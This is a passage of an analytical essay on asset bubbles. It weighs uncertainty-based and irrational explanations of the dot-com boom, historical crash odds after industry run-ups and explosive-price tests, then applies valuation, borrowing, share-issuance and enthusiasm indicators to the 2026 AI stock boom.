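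Pástor and Veronesi object that this calculation treats growth as known. *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004) gives the example of a share priced at 50 times next year's dividend when investors require a 20% return. If growth is certain, it has to be 18% to justify that price. If growth is uncertain and spread evenly around an average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, an average of 13.06% is enough.

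This sounds far more reasonable, but the range of possible growth rates now reaches 19.99%, just below the required return. The example therefore also depends on a small probability of a nearly infinite value, with about 60% of the share's value coming from the 7% of outcomes in which dividends grow by more than 19% a year forever.

Their full model avoids this by assuming a 5% chance each year that competition will wipe out Nasdaq companies' unusual profits, which therefore last 20 years on average. When the index peaked on March 10, 2000, the companies cost 8.55 times their book value. Suppose investors required 3% a year more from shares in general than from safe bonds, and expected Nasdaq companies to earn 3 points a year more on their book value than established companies. If they had been certain of that forecast, a fair price would have been 4.87 times book value. With a standard deviation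 of 3.38 points around the forecast, it would have been 8.55 times.

Pástor and Veronesi chose that level of uncertainty to match the price, then checked it against volatility. Greater uncertainty should make prices swing more, because investors revise their expectations more with each piece of news. In the model, 3.38 points of uncertainty produces volatility of 47% a year, while no uncertainty produces only 25%. Actual volatility was 41% in March 2000 and 47% over the whole year. The best evidence for their view is that one assumption accounts for both the price and its swings.

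They can also account for the crash. Nasdaq companies' profitability fell from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000. By their calculation, that news should have cut the index from 6.9 to 3.4 times book value, and it fell to 3.5. Prices fall in this explanation because profits are lower than expected, whereas in their 2009 paper prices fall because risk rises.

The results give less support to the prices of individual companies. Yahoo's price implied a 1 in 152 chance that it would be more profitable over the next 12 years than Microsoft had been over the previous 12, which seems possible. Amazon and Priceline needed to earn about 10 percentage points a year more than established companies. The result for the whole index also depends heavily on how long unusual profits last. If they last 15 years instead of 20, investors had to expect an advantage of 5 percentage points instead of 3.

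Ofek and Richardson also reply to such defenses that a company's possibilities must eventually turn into revenue. Uncertainty lowers the average growth rate needed to justify a price, but not the average profit. Their 50 online retailers were worth $72.7 billion and had sales of $4.5 billion. For investors to earn 16% a year until 2010, and for the shares then to trade at 20 times earnings, the retailers' average profit that year had to be about $16 billion. At the 1.9% margin of ordinary retailers, this required sales of more than $840 billion, about twice Walmart's. If the group had only a one-in-ten chance of success and would otherwise be worthless, it needed ten times those sales when it succeeded, more than all the shops in America sold. Only much higher margins could have made that possible.

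Some prices in 2000 were wrong on any forecast. On March 2, the technology company 3Com sold 6% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, to the public. By the end of the day Palm was worth $53.4 billion, but 3Com, which still owned the other 94%, was worth only $28.5 billion. Investors were in effect valuing the rest of 3Com at about minus $22 billion. Uncertainty about Palm's future can't explain this, because any forecast for Palm applied equally to the shares 3Com held. The gap lasted more than two months, partly because few people could borrow Palm shares to sell them short.

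Pástor and Veronesi accept that some investors behaved irrationally but claim only that irrationality isn't needed to explain the Nasdaq's level. The two sides are also partly discussing different companies. The Nasdaq included Microsoft, Intel and Dell, which had large profits, while Ofek and Richardson's 400 internet companies made up only 6% of the US market's value. Uncertainty may well justify most of the Nasdaq's price without justifying the price of the average internet company.

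### How to tell the two accounts apart

Volatility alone can't show whether a price was reasonable. Ofek and Richardson found that internet shares moved by 7.4% on a typical day, about twice as much as other shares, and they suspect irrational trading. Pástor and Veronesi interpret similar swings as a sign of uncertainty. An expensive share with a steady price would be more revealing, because uncertainty could not easily explain it. But across 2,691 Nasdaq companies in 2000, Pástor and Veronesi found that the companies whose prices took the most uncertainty to explain tended to have the most volatile shares.

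Wang and Chen see bubble-like pricing mainly in privately held AI labs, speculative data centers, and application companies with thin profits. Private companies have no daily share price, so nobody could run the volatility test on Anthropic until it went public in November 2026.

A better test is how strongly AI shares move with the rest of the market, which is measured by their beta. In Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model, these betas rise as the economy gets closer to adopting the new technology, and other companies' shares fall too, though by less. A burst bubble that damages lenders would also raise betas, but only after prices had begun to fall. Nasdaq's beta began to rise in 1997, three years before the peak, which favors the model. The evidence from the autumn of 2026 is mixed. Most other shares held up when chip shares crashed in early November, contrary to the model, but by November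 20 the Dow Jones index of large, established companies had also entered a correction.

If Pástor and Veronesi are right, AI shares should fall while businesses are adopting the technology, and productivity should accelerate soon afterwards. If shares collapsed while businesses were giving up on AI, the boom would have been either a reasonable bet that failed or a bubble. To avoid the circularity in the internet case, researchers would have to measure adoption without using share prices, for example by surveying businesses.

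The model may also fit AI badly. It assumes that the new technology stays tiny until the economy switches to it, so it leaves out the possibility of a huge building boom. Pástor and Veronesi acknowledge this, citing the fiber that lay unused after the 1990s, and say that irrational investors may have contributed to both the overbuilding and the high prices. Spending on AI is already so large that the Wachters could infer from it a belief in a very large productivity boom. The risk that AI disappoints is therefore already a risk to the whole economy, and investors should require extra return for bearing it. Uncertainty is thus a weaker justification for AI share prices in 2026 than it was for Nasdaq prices in 2000.

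In October 2025, Fox used this work to predict that the valuation ratios of AI shares would fall as the technology's economic role became clearer. Forward multiples had fallen by November 2026, but they would also have fallen if investors expected an earnings bubble to end. If Fox's explanation is right, profits should keep growing after the multiples have fallen, whereas in an earnings bubble they will soon fall too.

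## What past run-ups show about predicting crashes

Fox's prediction will take years to check, but investors and regulators want to know whether a boom is sound while it is still under way. They can learn something from how earlier booms ended if they also count the ones that ended well. Financial histories mostly describe booms that crashed, which makes a crash look inevitable after any steep rise.

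Robin Greenwood of Harvard Business School and two co-authors compiled a more complete list of past run-ups in response to Fama, who would call a run-up a bubble only if someone could predict its end.

### Forty booms in American industries

In *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), Greenwood, Shleifer and You measured the share returns of 48 US industries, such as software, coal and restaurants, from 1926 to 2014. They defined a run-up as a gain of at least 100% in two years that beat the market's return by at least 100 percentage points. The industry also had to be up at least 50% over five years, to exclude recoveries from slumps.

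They found only 40 run-ups between 1928 and 2012. They count a run-up as ending in a crash if the industry's shares fall at least 40% from any level reached in the following two years, and 21 of the 40 did. An industry has a 14% chance of falling that far in an ordinary two-year period, so a crash was nearly four times as likely after a run-up. Most of the crashes were sudden. In 17 of the 21, the industry lost at least 20% in a single month.

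Greenwood and colleagues repeated the analysis with broader sectors in other countries, using data from 1985 to 2014. They found 107 run-ups in 31 countries, and 53 of them, about half, crashed, compared with a normal rate of 24%. This is only a partial check on the American result, because many countries shared the same technology and commodity booms.

The odds depend heavily on the size of the run-up:

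| Gain over two years, at least | US run-ups | Crashed | Beat safe bonds by another 40 points | Average two-year return above safe bonds | Run-ups abroad | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | +11% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | 0% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | −10% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | −30% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | −28% | 51 | 67% |
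| Any two-year period | – | 14% | – | +21% | – | 24% |

In the United States, the chance of a crash is four times as high in the fifth row as in the first, while the chance of another large gain is slightly lower.

### Why Fama and his critics can both claim the result

On average, the 40 industries gained 7% in the year after the run-up and nothing over two years, about the same as the whole market. These averages support Fama's argument that returns after a steep rise are not unusually low. But the two-year average is zero because large gains and losses cancel out. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average over those two years, and the other 19 gained 46%.

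Software shares met the definition of a run-up in October 1992 and gained another 42% over two years. They met it again in March 1999 and lost 36%. Someone who knew only that the shares had doubled could not have told the two cases apart.

Even a correct warning usually comes too early to be profitable. In the 21 crashes, shares peaked about six months after the run-up first met the definition, at a price 30% higher on average. Computer hardware shares rose another 113% over 17 months before collapsing. One German sector met the definition in March 1998, almost two years before its peak. Two years after the warning, its shares were up 81%, even though the case counts as a crash.

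In slides also called *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood says that a central bank or regulator may care as much about the chance of a crash as about the average return. A bank that has lent against technology shares can fail in a crash even if patient shareholders come out ahead.

The averages also support Fama less than they seem to. Over an ordinary two-year period, an industry's shares earn 21% more than safe bonds, but after a run-up they earned 10% less. They kept pace with the market only because the whole market also trailed safe bonds by 10%. Comparing a booming industry with the market hides a fall that both share, and the problem grows with the size of the industry. If a sector that makes up 40% of the market halves in value while everything else stays level, the market falls 20%, so the sector trails the market by only 30 points.

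In the draft version of *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) find that the chance of a crash rises with the size of the run-up, whereas models of rational bubbles usually assume that it is constant. They also doubt that Pástor and Veronesi's model of technological revolutions can explain sudden crashes, since the return that investors require should change gradually. The average fall in that model takes five years. But many of the 40 run-ups, such as those in tobacco and coal, had nothing to do with a new technology, so they are a weak test of the model.

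### Stock markets that doubled in a year

William Goetzmann found much lower odds of a crash in *Bubble Investing* (2015), which studied whole national stock markets instead of industries. His data cover 42 markets from 1900 to 2014, according to the NBER's *Market Bubbles* (2016). O'Mahony's *Bubble phobia will cost investors* reports that markets doubled within a single year 72 times and lost at least half their value the following year in only three of those cases. About 10% of the markets that doubled went on to give back the whole gain. Goetzmann concludes that a boom makes a crash only slightly more likely than usual.

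Much of the difference comes from definitions. Suppose a price doubles to $100, rises to $160 within months and ends the next year at $90. Greenwood would count this as a crash, because the price has fallen 44% from its peak. Goetzmann would not, because it is only 10% below its level at the end of the boom. A whole market is also steadier than one industry, because gains in some industries offset losses in others.

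*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) counts 394 months in which large US shares had risen at least 50% over the previous three years. Within five years, prices rose another 50% after 144 of those months and lost the entire gain after 50. In 65 months, prices had doubled over the previous three years. They doubled again after 7 of those months and lost the entire gain after 10. These months are not independent cases, because one boom can supply dozens of overlapping months. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler also warn that the United States was an unusually successful market, so its record may make recovery look more certain than it is.

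Goetzmann and colleagues tested Greenwood's method on 68 industries from 1871 to 1938, a period mostly before his data begin. They found 52 run-ups, and again the average return afterwards was close to zero. But among industries that had doubled within 12 months, crashes and further booms were both much more likely than usual.

That last finding conflicts with the table above, in which large further gains do not become more common. The difference matters because higher crash odds alone don't show that shares are overpriced. If large gains and large losses both become more likely, the shares are risky but may be fairly priced, like the share with a 10% chance of being worth $500. If only large losses become more likely, buyers are paying too much.

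Volatility does not fully explain Greenwood's result. Volatile shares are more likely both to double and to crash, but when Greenwood and colleagues controlled for past volatility, the estimated effect of a run-up on the chance of a crash fell by only about an eighth. The two teams' findings are more similar than their summaries suggest. Goetzmann and colleagues also found unusually low returns after one-year booms in the data since 1926, and the shortfall disappeared only when they subtracted the market's return. Returns without that subtraction are more relevant to an investor who can move to safe bonds.

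### What set the crashes apart

Investors in a boom know more than how far prices have risen. Greenwood and colleagues compared the 21 run-ups that crashed with the 19 that did not, using features with data back to the 1920s or, for sales, the 1950s. Their rule for each feature was to sell if the industry scored beyond the average of the run-ups that crashed. The last two columns show how many run-ups each rule picked out and how many of those crashed.

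| Feature | Average if it crashed | Average if it did not | Picked out | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in volatility over a year (places in a ranking out of 100) | +9 | −3 | 11 | 10 |
| CAPE of the whole US market | 25 | 19 | 11 | 9 |
| Age of companies (ranking out of 100, older is higher) | 72 | 57 | 15 | 12 |
| Acceleration (two-year gain minus the first year's gain) | 123 points | 90 points | 17 | 13 |
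| Lead of newer companies' shares over older ones | +5 points | −2 points | 10 | 7 |
| Companies that increased their share count by 5% or more | 34% | 22% | 13 | 9 |
| Turnover (ranking out of 100) | 67 | 70 | 19 | 9 |
| Sales growth | 29% | 23% | 20 | about half |

A rise in volatility was the most reliable warning. Crashes followed in 10 of the 11 cases where it appeared, but it missed 11 of the 21 crashes. The rule on share issuance missed 12. Acceleration caught 13 and gave four false alarms.

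Turnover, the share of a company's stock that changes hands, did not help predict crashes. Trading was heavy in most of the run-ups, but no heavier in those that crashed, although the paper's abstract lists turnover among the useful features.

Fast sales growth, the usual defense of an expensive industry, did not protect against a crash in this sample either. The industries that crashed had been growing slightly faster than the others. Greenwood's team did not test profits, so the result does not show that profits are equally useless as a guide.

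Holding all 40 industries for two years returned nothing on average. Selling the industries whose volatility had risen and buying safe bonds instead would have earned 10%, and following the acceleration rule would have earned 11%. Over one year, no rule reliably beat simply holding the shares, because prices often kept rising for months after the warning. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that the rules also had an unfair advantage, because each threshold was based on the average of the crashes, which no investor could have known beforehand.

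With so few cases, some features may look useful by luck. If 11 useless and unrelated features each had a 5% chance of passing a test, there would be a 43% chance that at least one passed. Greenwood and colleagues therefore raised the standard of proof. Only acceleration met the strictest standard. The change in volatility and the lead of newer companies also met a looser one, which accepts that about a tenth of the findings may be false.

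The international data confirm only part of this. Acceleration and the lead of newer companies also passed the looser test, but the change in volatility did not. Company age passed in the opposite direction, since the run-ups that crashed involved younger companies abroad but older ones in the United States. This reversal makes company age a poor guide to whether other run-ups will crash.

The sample also provides less evidence than its size suggests, because industries tend to boom together. The 21 American crashes fall into about eight periods. Automobiles, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities all crashed after 1929, and the dot-com crash accounts for most of the cases around 2000. Even if the 40 run-ups had been independent, 21 crashes would be consistent with a true crash rate anywhere from 36% to 68%. If chip, software and hardware shares all collapse after the AI boom, they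 will add only one more period to the sample.

### What Greenwood made of AI shares

In January 2026, NPR asked Greenwood to apply his clues to AI. As Guo reported in *Are we in an AI bubble?*, Greenwood thought the shares were expensive, but less so than at the peak of earlier bubbles. Volatility had risen in parts of the market, but there was little sign of acceleration in the rising prices of shares such as Microsoft and Meta. His verdict was "early bubble", and he stressed that none of the clues is conclusive.

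Acceleration was the missing clue, and it had the best statistical support of any feature in his study, so his caution was reasonable. Events since then have been close to his historical averages. The Philadelphia chip index peaked five months after the interview and had lost almost 40% by mid-November, close to his threshold for a crash. Microsoft and Meta, the companies in his example, held up better than the chip makers.

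He doesn't deserve full credit, though, because "early bubble" has no deadline and no probability. His data would have supported a forecast with both: if an industry's shares had doubled and had beaten the market by 100 percentage points, there was about a 50% chance that they would fall 40% within two years.

### Looking for explosive prices

Greenwood's measure of acceleration is a single number for a two-year period. Statisticians can look for something similar day by day, and estimate when it began and ended, by applying to share prices the kind of test that Engsted ran on the ratio of price to dividends. The steps are:

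1. Take the prices up to some early date and estimate how each day's price depends on the price the day before. In its simplest form, the equation is today's price = constant + *δ* × yesterday's price + a random change.
2. Check whether *δ* is above 1, which would make the price explosive. At exactly 1 the price is a random walk, meaning that past prices do not help to predict the next change.
3. Multiply *δ* − 1 by the number of days, and compare the result with a threshold that a random walk would rarely exceed.
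4. Add the next day's price and repeat until the data run out. The episode starts when the result first rises above the threshold and ends when it falls back.

This version keeps the same first day and makes the window longer each time. Versions designed to find several bubbles also move the first day forward.

A coefficient slightly above 1 is normal for a healthy company. If a share pays no dividend and its investors require 10% a year, its fair price should grow 10% a year, or a daily coefficient of about 1.0004 over 250 trading days. The test therefore needs a threshold above ordinary growth.

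A test for explosive price growth must also allow for changes in volatility. When a share's daily moves become larger, a few big gains in a row can look like the start of an explosion. In *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026), Sarkar and Wells, two statisticians at Cornell University, argue that the standard method gives too many false alarms because it assumes constant volatility. They simulated random walks whose volatility changes over time and chose a threshold that only a tenth of them exceeded. They set a separate threshold for detecting the end of an episode, since a price that has already been exploding behaves differently from one that has not.

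With 1,000 days of prices, their thresholds start an episode when the coefficient reaches about 1.0007 and end it when the coefficient drops below about 1.0035. At 1.0007, the gap between the price and its base level grows by about 19% a year, and at 1.0035 it more than doubles each year. Because the ending threshold is higher than the starting one, only very steep rises should produce long episodes. They also require the coefficient to stay above the starting threshold for two months before they count an episode, and below the ending threshold for one month before they end it.

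Sarkar and Wells applied the test to 12 companies: Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron, Palantir, the chip manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes chip-making machines. Their data end in early 2026, before the chip index peaked.

| Company | Explosive episode |
|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC | From September 2025, still open at the end of the data |
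| Alphabet | From October 2025, still open |
| Micron | From October 2025, still open |
| Meta, Broadcom, Palantir, ASML | Short episodes |
| Apple, Microsoft, Amazon | None |

The correction greatly reduces the number of companies flagged as explosive. In a separate test of whether each share was explosive at all between 2022 and 2026, the standard method flagged 11 of the 12 companies, and the corrected one flagged six. For 2018 to 2020, the standard method flagged 10 of the 11 companies with enough data, and the corrected one flagged only Tesla. The Nasdaq index as a whole showed no explosive episode between 2020 and 2026, although the same test finds one in the 1990s.

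These dates are less precise than they look. Sarkar and Wells also give January to August 2024 for Nvidia's episode, and their method allows only one episode per company. In simulations with a bubble in the middle of the data, it found the start in 66% to 83% of cases, depending on how volatility behaved, compared with 62% to 76% for the standard method. When they estimated the coefficient for each company over 2022 to 2026, only Micron's was clearly above 1 by the usual 95% standard. The starting date may matter too, because most of the samples begin in 2022, a bad year for technology shares. Part of each rise was therefore a recovery, which Greenwood's five-year rule is meant to exclude.

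### Explosive profits and explosive optimism

Suppose two companies each earn $1 a share and their shares cost $20. Over two years, the first company's earnings grow to $4 a share, and its shares still sell for 20 times earnings. The second still earns $1, but excited investors now pay 80 times earnings. Both shares end at $80. If they rose along the same path, a test that uses only prices must give the same answer for both, although only the second now costs more relative to its profits.

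Nvidia was more like the first company. Sarkar and Wells treat its episode as the best confirmation of their method, because it began after unexpectedly good results in November 2023 and grew stronger after the next results in February 2024. But share prices also jump in a sound boom when profits beat expectations. Nvidia's shares rose from about $18 in January 2023 to $147 in November 2024, roughly eightfold. Yearly profit in its accounts rose from $4.4 billion to about $63 billion over the same period, more than fourteenfold. Its price-to-earnings ratio therefore fell over a period that includes the whole episode.

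The end of an episode does not necessarily mean a crash either. Nvidia's $147 price came two months after the date the test gives for the end of its episode. The same test dates the start of the Nasdaq's 1990s episode to April 1995, when the index was a little above 800. The index was still above 1,100 at the bottom of the crash in October 2002, so someone who bought when the episode began and held through the collapse still made money.

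Dividing the price by earnings before running the test would separate the two companies in the example. But it would probably not have flagged the chip makers in the autumn of 2026, when their multiples were low. It also could not have shown whether their profits would last.

Micron is the hardest case. It makes memory chips, and that industry has a long history of booms and slumps. Sarkar and Wells link the steep rise in its share price to investors' new belief that the memory used in AI computers will stay scarce, so that profits will no longer follow the old cycle. The rise was a sensible response to news if that belief was right, but if it was wrong, investors were paying boom prices for profits that would not last. Memory-chip shares fell between June and November 2026, which suggests that many investors changed their minds. Investors could not have worked out from past prices which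 view was correct, because that depended on how long customers would keep buying.

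## Warning signs in the AI boom: valuations, borrowing and share sales

Past prices could not show investors whether Micron's profits would last, so many investors look for other warnings. They ask how much shares cost relative to profits, how much the industry borrows, whether companies are selling their own stock and how excited the public is. A sign is useful only if it would look different in a sound boom and an overpriced one:

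| Sign | Sound boom | Overpriced boom |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | Prices rise in line with profits, and the profits last | Prices outrun profits, or the profits are temporary |
| Borrowing | Lenders rely on long contracts with customers who can pay from their own income | Borrowers need new loans to repay old ones, or their customers need new investors |
| Share sales | Companies sell shares to pay for good projects | Companies sell shares because buyers will overpay |
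| Enthusiasm | Investors expect higher profits | Investors think shares cost too much but expect to resell them for more |

### Why two price ratios disagree

In late 2025 Nvidia briefly became the first company worth more than $5 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *The AI boom is not a bubble*. That was about 39 times its annual profit at the rate it was then earning. By November 10, 2026, the multiple had fallen to about 16 because Nvidia's market value had dropped by about a fifth and its quarterly profit had doubled.

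The valuation of the market as a whole also fell. The data company FactSet put the forward P/E of the S&P 500 at 22.0 at the end of 2025. 24/7 Wall St. reports that it was down to 17.7 by November 5, 2026, its lowest since November 2023 and below its ten-year average of 19.1. The ratio fell because analysts had raised their earnings forecasts by 34% in 2026, while prices had risen 7%. Most of the drop came before the November crash. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) shows that the ratio had already dropped 13.5% by October 21, when share prices were still up 13.3% for the year.

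CAPE hardly moved between September and November. It was 40.3 in September, the highest since it reached 44.2 in late 1999, according to Leger's *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (2026). *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026), from The Culled Criterion, a site that uses AI to help write its articles, puts it near 39 in early November.

The difference comes from the ten-year average of profits in CAPE's denominator. Suppose that average is $100 a year. If a year that earned $70 drops out and one that earned $190 replaces it, the average rises only 12%, to $112. Analysts, by contrast, can raise their forecast of next year's profits by a third within months.

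A price of 17.7 times forecast profits and 39 times average profits over the past decade (CAPE) means that analysts expect next year's profits to be about 2.2 times that average. If profits grew by a steady 3% a year after inflation, next year's would be only about 1.2 times the average. Part of the gap arises because analysts usually leave out costs they consider one-off, while CAPE includes them.

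The forward P/E treats the jump in profits as permanent, while CAPE treats the average of the past ten years as normal, which is surely too low for a company like Nvidia. Klement estimates that US earnings are almost 60% above trend. If they fell back to trend and prices didn't change, the multiple of 17.7 would rise to about 28, which is between the forward P/E and CAPE.

Recent results are a small reason to distrust the forecasts. Companies beat them by an average of 7.5% over the past five years. In the third quarter of 2026 they were beating them by only 2.7%, the narrowest margin in about four years, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026). Forecasts that used to be cautious may now be about right or too high. If analysts' yearly forecasts have lost the same amount of caution, 17.7 today corresponds to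 about 18.5 on the old standard, which is still below the ten-year average.

Optimists think the market has become cheaper. Yardeni (2026), in *US MARKETS CALL*, described an "earnings-led bull market" and treated the November 5 crash as a chance to buy. Grantham's firm, GMO (2026), points out that in October 1929 and March 2000 investors paid record multiples, 21 and 35, for record earnings. In January, GMO thought investors were again treating boom conditions as permanent. By November, profits were still at a record but, unlike at those two peaks, the forward multiple was not.

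Leger finds that high valuations have limited power to predict returns over one to five years. His CAPE-based model predicts a return of 1.3% a year before inflation over the next 16 years, which would turn $100 into $123. The same $100 would become about $214 at 4.86% a year, the yield on ten-year US government bonds in early November. But CAPE goes back only to 1881, so there have been just nine separate 16-year periods to learn from.

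Neither ratio can distinguish a sound boom from an earnings bubble, because how to read them depends on how much of the recent profit will last. Together they suggest that a repeat of 2000 is less likely, since large companies' share prices have not risen much faster than their profits.

### What growth a price implies

An investor who distrusts forecasts can ask instead what growth the price already assumes. Rearranging the constant-growth formula gives

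implied growth = required return − payout share ÷ (price ÷ next year's earnings)

The answer depends on how much of their earnings companies hand to shareholders. With a required return of 9%, the implied yearly growth of profits for ever is as follows:

| Price ÷ next year's earnings | 75% paid out | 50% paid out | 25% paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.0 (end of 2025) | 5.6% | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| 17.7 (November 5, 2026) | 4.8% | 6.2% | 7.6% |
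| 28 (same price, profits back on trend) | 6.3% | 7.2% | 8.1% |

US output has grown by about 4.5% a year since 2000 before subtracting inflation, and profits cannot outgrow the economy forever, so November's price looks reasonable at a payout of 75%. But big technology companies have been spending their cash on data centers instead of buying back shares. If the market's payout fell from 75% to 50% during 2026, the growth implied by share prices rose from 5.6% to 6.2% even though the multiple fell. Shareholders would be giving up cash now for more growth later, and whether that is a good trade depends on what the data centers earn.

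For a single fast-growing company, a ten-year horizon is more realistic than for ever. The test that showed Cisco's buyers needing 40% a year assumed a 10% return, no dividends and a price of 20 times earnings at the end. On the same assumptions:

| Company and date | Price ÷ yearly earnings | Earnings growth needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco, March 2000 | 222 | 40% a year |
| Meta and Alphabet, late 2025 | 25–30 | 12–15% a year |
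| Nvidia, November 10, 2026 | 16 | 8% a year |
| Nvidia, if its profit first halves | 32 | 15% a year |

Large companies have often managed annual growth of 12–15%, though rarely for a whole decade. Nvidia needed only 8% to justify its share price, and less after allowing for the cash it returns to shareholders. But if current profits are a peak, as the last row assumes, Nvidia would have to grow twice as fast from a much lower base.

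Capital Economics, the research firm where John Higgins works, is more pessimistic about growth. In September it found that the expected earnings growth of leading AI companies, compared with the economy's, was as stretched as in the dot-com years, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say*. Its best guess was that the bubble would begin to burst in 2027. Stretched forecasts are compatible with the low implied growth in the table, because analysts can forecast too much growth without investors paying for all of it. In November, forecasts for chip makers looked more exaggerated than their share prices.

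### Borrowing

Data centers require large investments before they earn any revenue. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that an AI data center campus costs about $41 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, a 200-megawatt campus, which uses as much electricity as 170,000 US households, costs $8.2 billion. Chips and other computing equipment account for $5.6 billion, the buildings for $2.2 billion and extra power supply for $0.4 billion.

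Van Nieuwerburgh projects that US builders will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032, which at $41 billion per gigawatt would cost $7.5 trillion. Early spending on another 118 gigawatts that would open later brings the 2025–2032 total to the $10.3 trillion that Peck cited. Van Nieuwerburgh finds this larger, relative to the economy, than the US canal, railroad, electricity, highway and telecom booms. But the total is projected from plans, and companies have recently been canceling projects at a much faster rate.

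The biggest builders of AI infrastructure (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. They would have to raise the rest from lenders and new shareholders.

Much of the new debt does not appear in the hyperscalers' own accounts. Typically, a separate company owns the data center and a hyperscaler rents it. Developers, infrastructure funds and private equity firms put up some of the money, and banks and private credit funds lend most of the rest. Some of the loans become bonds that other investors buy. Lenders accept this arrangement because a rich tenant has promised to pay rent. Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, expects leases and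 other hidden obligations to add about $3 trillion to debt of this kind over ten years, according to a translated summary of his October 2026 essay on the Chinese site 虎嗅网.

Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and turns out to be worth only $5 billion. If a hyperscaler paid for it in cash, its shareholders bear the whole $5 billion loss. If a separate company owns it and leases it to the hyperscaler, having raised $2 billion from investors and $8 billion in loans, the lease determines who bears the loss. If the hyperscaler must pay the agreed rent for the data center's whole life, it still bears the loss. If it can leave after a few years, the investors lose their $2 billion, the lenders lose $3 billion and the hyperscaler loses nothing. Boris Vallée, a finance professor quoted in INSEAD's *Are We in an AI Bubble?* (2026), worries that large technology companies are designing such exits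 for themselves, which would pass their losses to the financial system.

Debt also makes it harder for a company to wait out a slump. Cisco shareholders who held on eventually got their money back because the company owed almost nothing. A borrower that misses a payment can lose everything, even if demand recovers a year later. Lenders who have lost money on data centers also lend less to other businesses, so people who never bought an AI share may lose their jobs.

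The short life of the chips makes this worse. If lenders finance 80% of the $8.2 billion campus and the owner repays them in equal parts over 15 years, it still owes $3.9 billion after six years. By then the chips may be worthless, and the buildings and power supply cost only $2.6 billion when new. The owner would then have to borrow for new chips before it had paid off the old ones.

Borrowing alone does not show that a boom is overpriced, because sound utilities and railroads also borrow. A better test is whether the loans outlast the leases and equipment behind them, and whether the tenants have their own income. Outsiders often can't see those terms. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that these financing structures make risks harder to observe and more likely to materialize together. Debt is therefore more useful for judging how much damage a fall in prices would do than for predicting one.

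### Companies that sell their own shares

Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management and a former finance professor, looks for four warning signs of a bubble, which he calls "horsemen": overvaluation, widespread belief in a bubble, inflows of new money, and issuance, which means companies selling more of their own stock than they buy back. In Acadian's *Bubble Watch, Part 1*, he says he would choose issuance if he could use only one signal to predict long-term returns. He reasons that managers know their company better than outsiders do, so they tend to sell shares when the price is high and buy them back when it is low.

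In January 2026, when share issuance was the one warning sign still missing, Lamont denied that AI was a bubble. By November he put the chance of one at 70% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*). US companies had issued a net $2.4 trillion of shares over the previous 12 months, after buying back a net $69 billion in the 12 months before that. The $2.4 trillion was 3.1% of the market's value, still below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021.

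SpaceX's public offering in June accounts for $2.2 trillion of net issuance, because Lamont counts a newly listed company at its full market value. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, or about 0.25% of the market. Anthropic sold shares worth about $81 billion on November 19, in the largest public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Those shares were about 5% of the company, but Lamont's method would add its full $1.6 trillion value, raising his measure to about 5% of the market even if no other company sold shares.

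US companies' net share issuance without SpaceX, $192 billion, is more informative than the total that includes it. The seven largest technology companies, known as the Magnificent Seven, bought back a net $144 billion of shares in the year to November 2024 but issued a net $276 billion in the latest year. All other US companies except SpaceX must therefore have together bought back a net $84 billion or so. Meta plans to raise nearly $98 billion from new shares for its AI spending, about 70% of its capital expenditure this year.

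Lamont suggests that managers may be selling shares because they think the market is overpriced or because they need money for data centers, and told *Fortune* that it could be both. Most of the selling comes from companies with data centers to build, which supports the second explanation. But managers who need money can also borrow it. If they thought their shares were worth twice the market price, they would be much better off borrowing $10 billion than selling shares they valued at $20 billion to raise it. Large share sales therefore suggest that managers do not consider their shares undervalued.

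Share sales had a mixed record as a warning sign in the price run-ups Greenwood studied. Lamont himself calls the case for a bubble less than a "slam dunk". He said he would become more certain if Anthropic's offering succeeded and hundreds of smaller companies followed, at about five a week.

Anthropic's offering succeeded after a rough start. The shares closed 17% above the $83 offer price on the first day but fell below it within a week, according to Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* By December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, Forlini reports, although the Nasdaq was falling that day. A lasting rush of small companies to the market, many with little revenue, would be a stronger warning than one famous listing, because it would show that investors had stopped being selective.

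### Popular excitement

Krugman remembers bars showing the financial channel CNBC instead of sports in the late 1990s, and television programs about flipping houses before the housing crash. He sees no such obsession with AI investing now. Established companies do most of the spending, and he jokes that the boom may be a "tech-bro midlife crisis", in which aging billionaires try to repeat their early success.

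If he is right, the enthusiasm is in boardrooms. But ordinary investors may also be excited, in ways that are harder to see because they now trade on their phones. *The four 'O's that shape a bubble* (Sharma, 2026) reports that US households held a record 52% of their wealth in shares, more than in 2000. Small investors had gone from making a third of trades in short-dated options, which are bets on price moves over a short period, to making more than half. Funds that borrow to magnify their bets had grown sevenfold in a decade, to about $140 billion.

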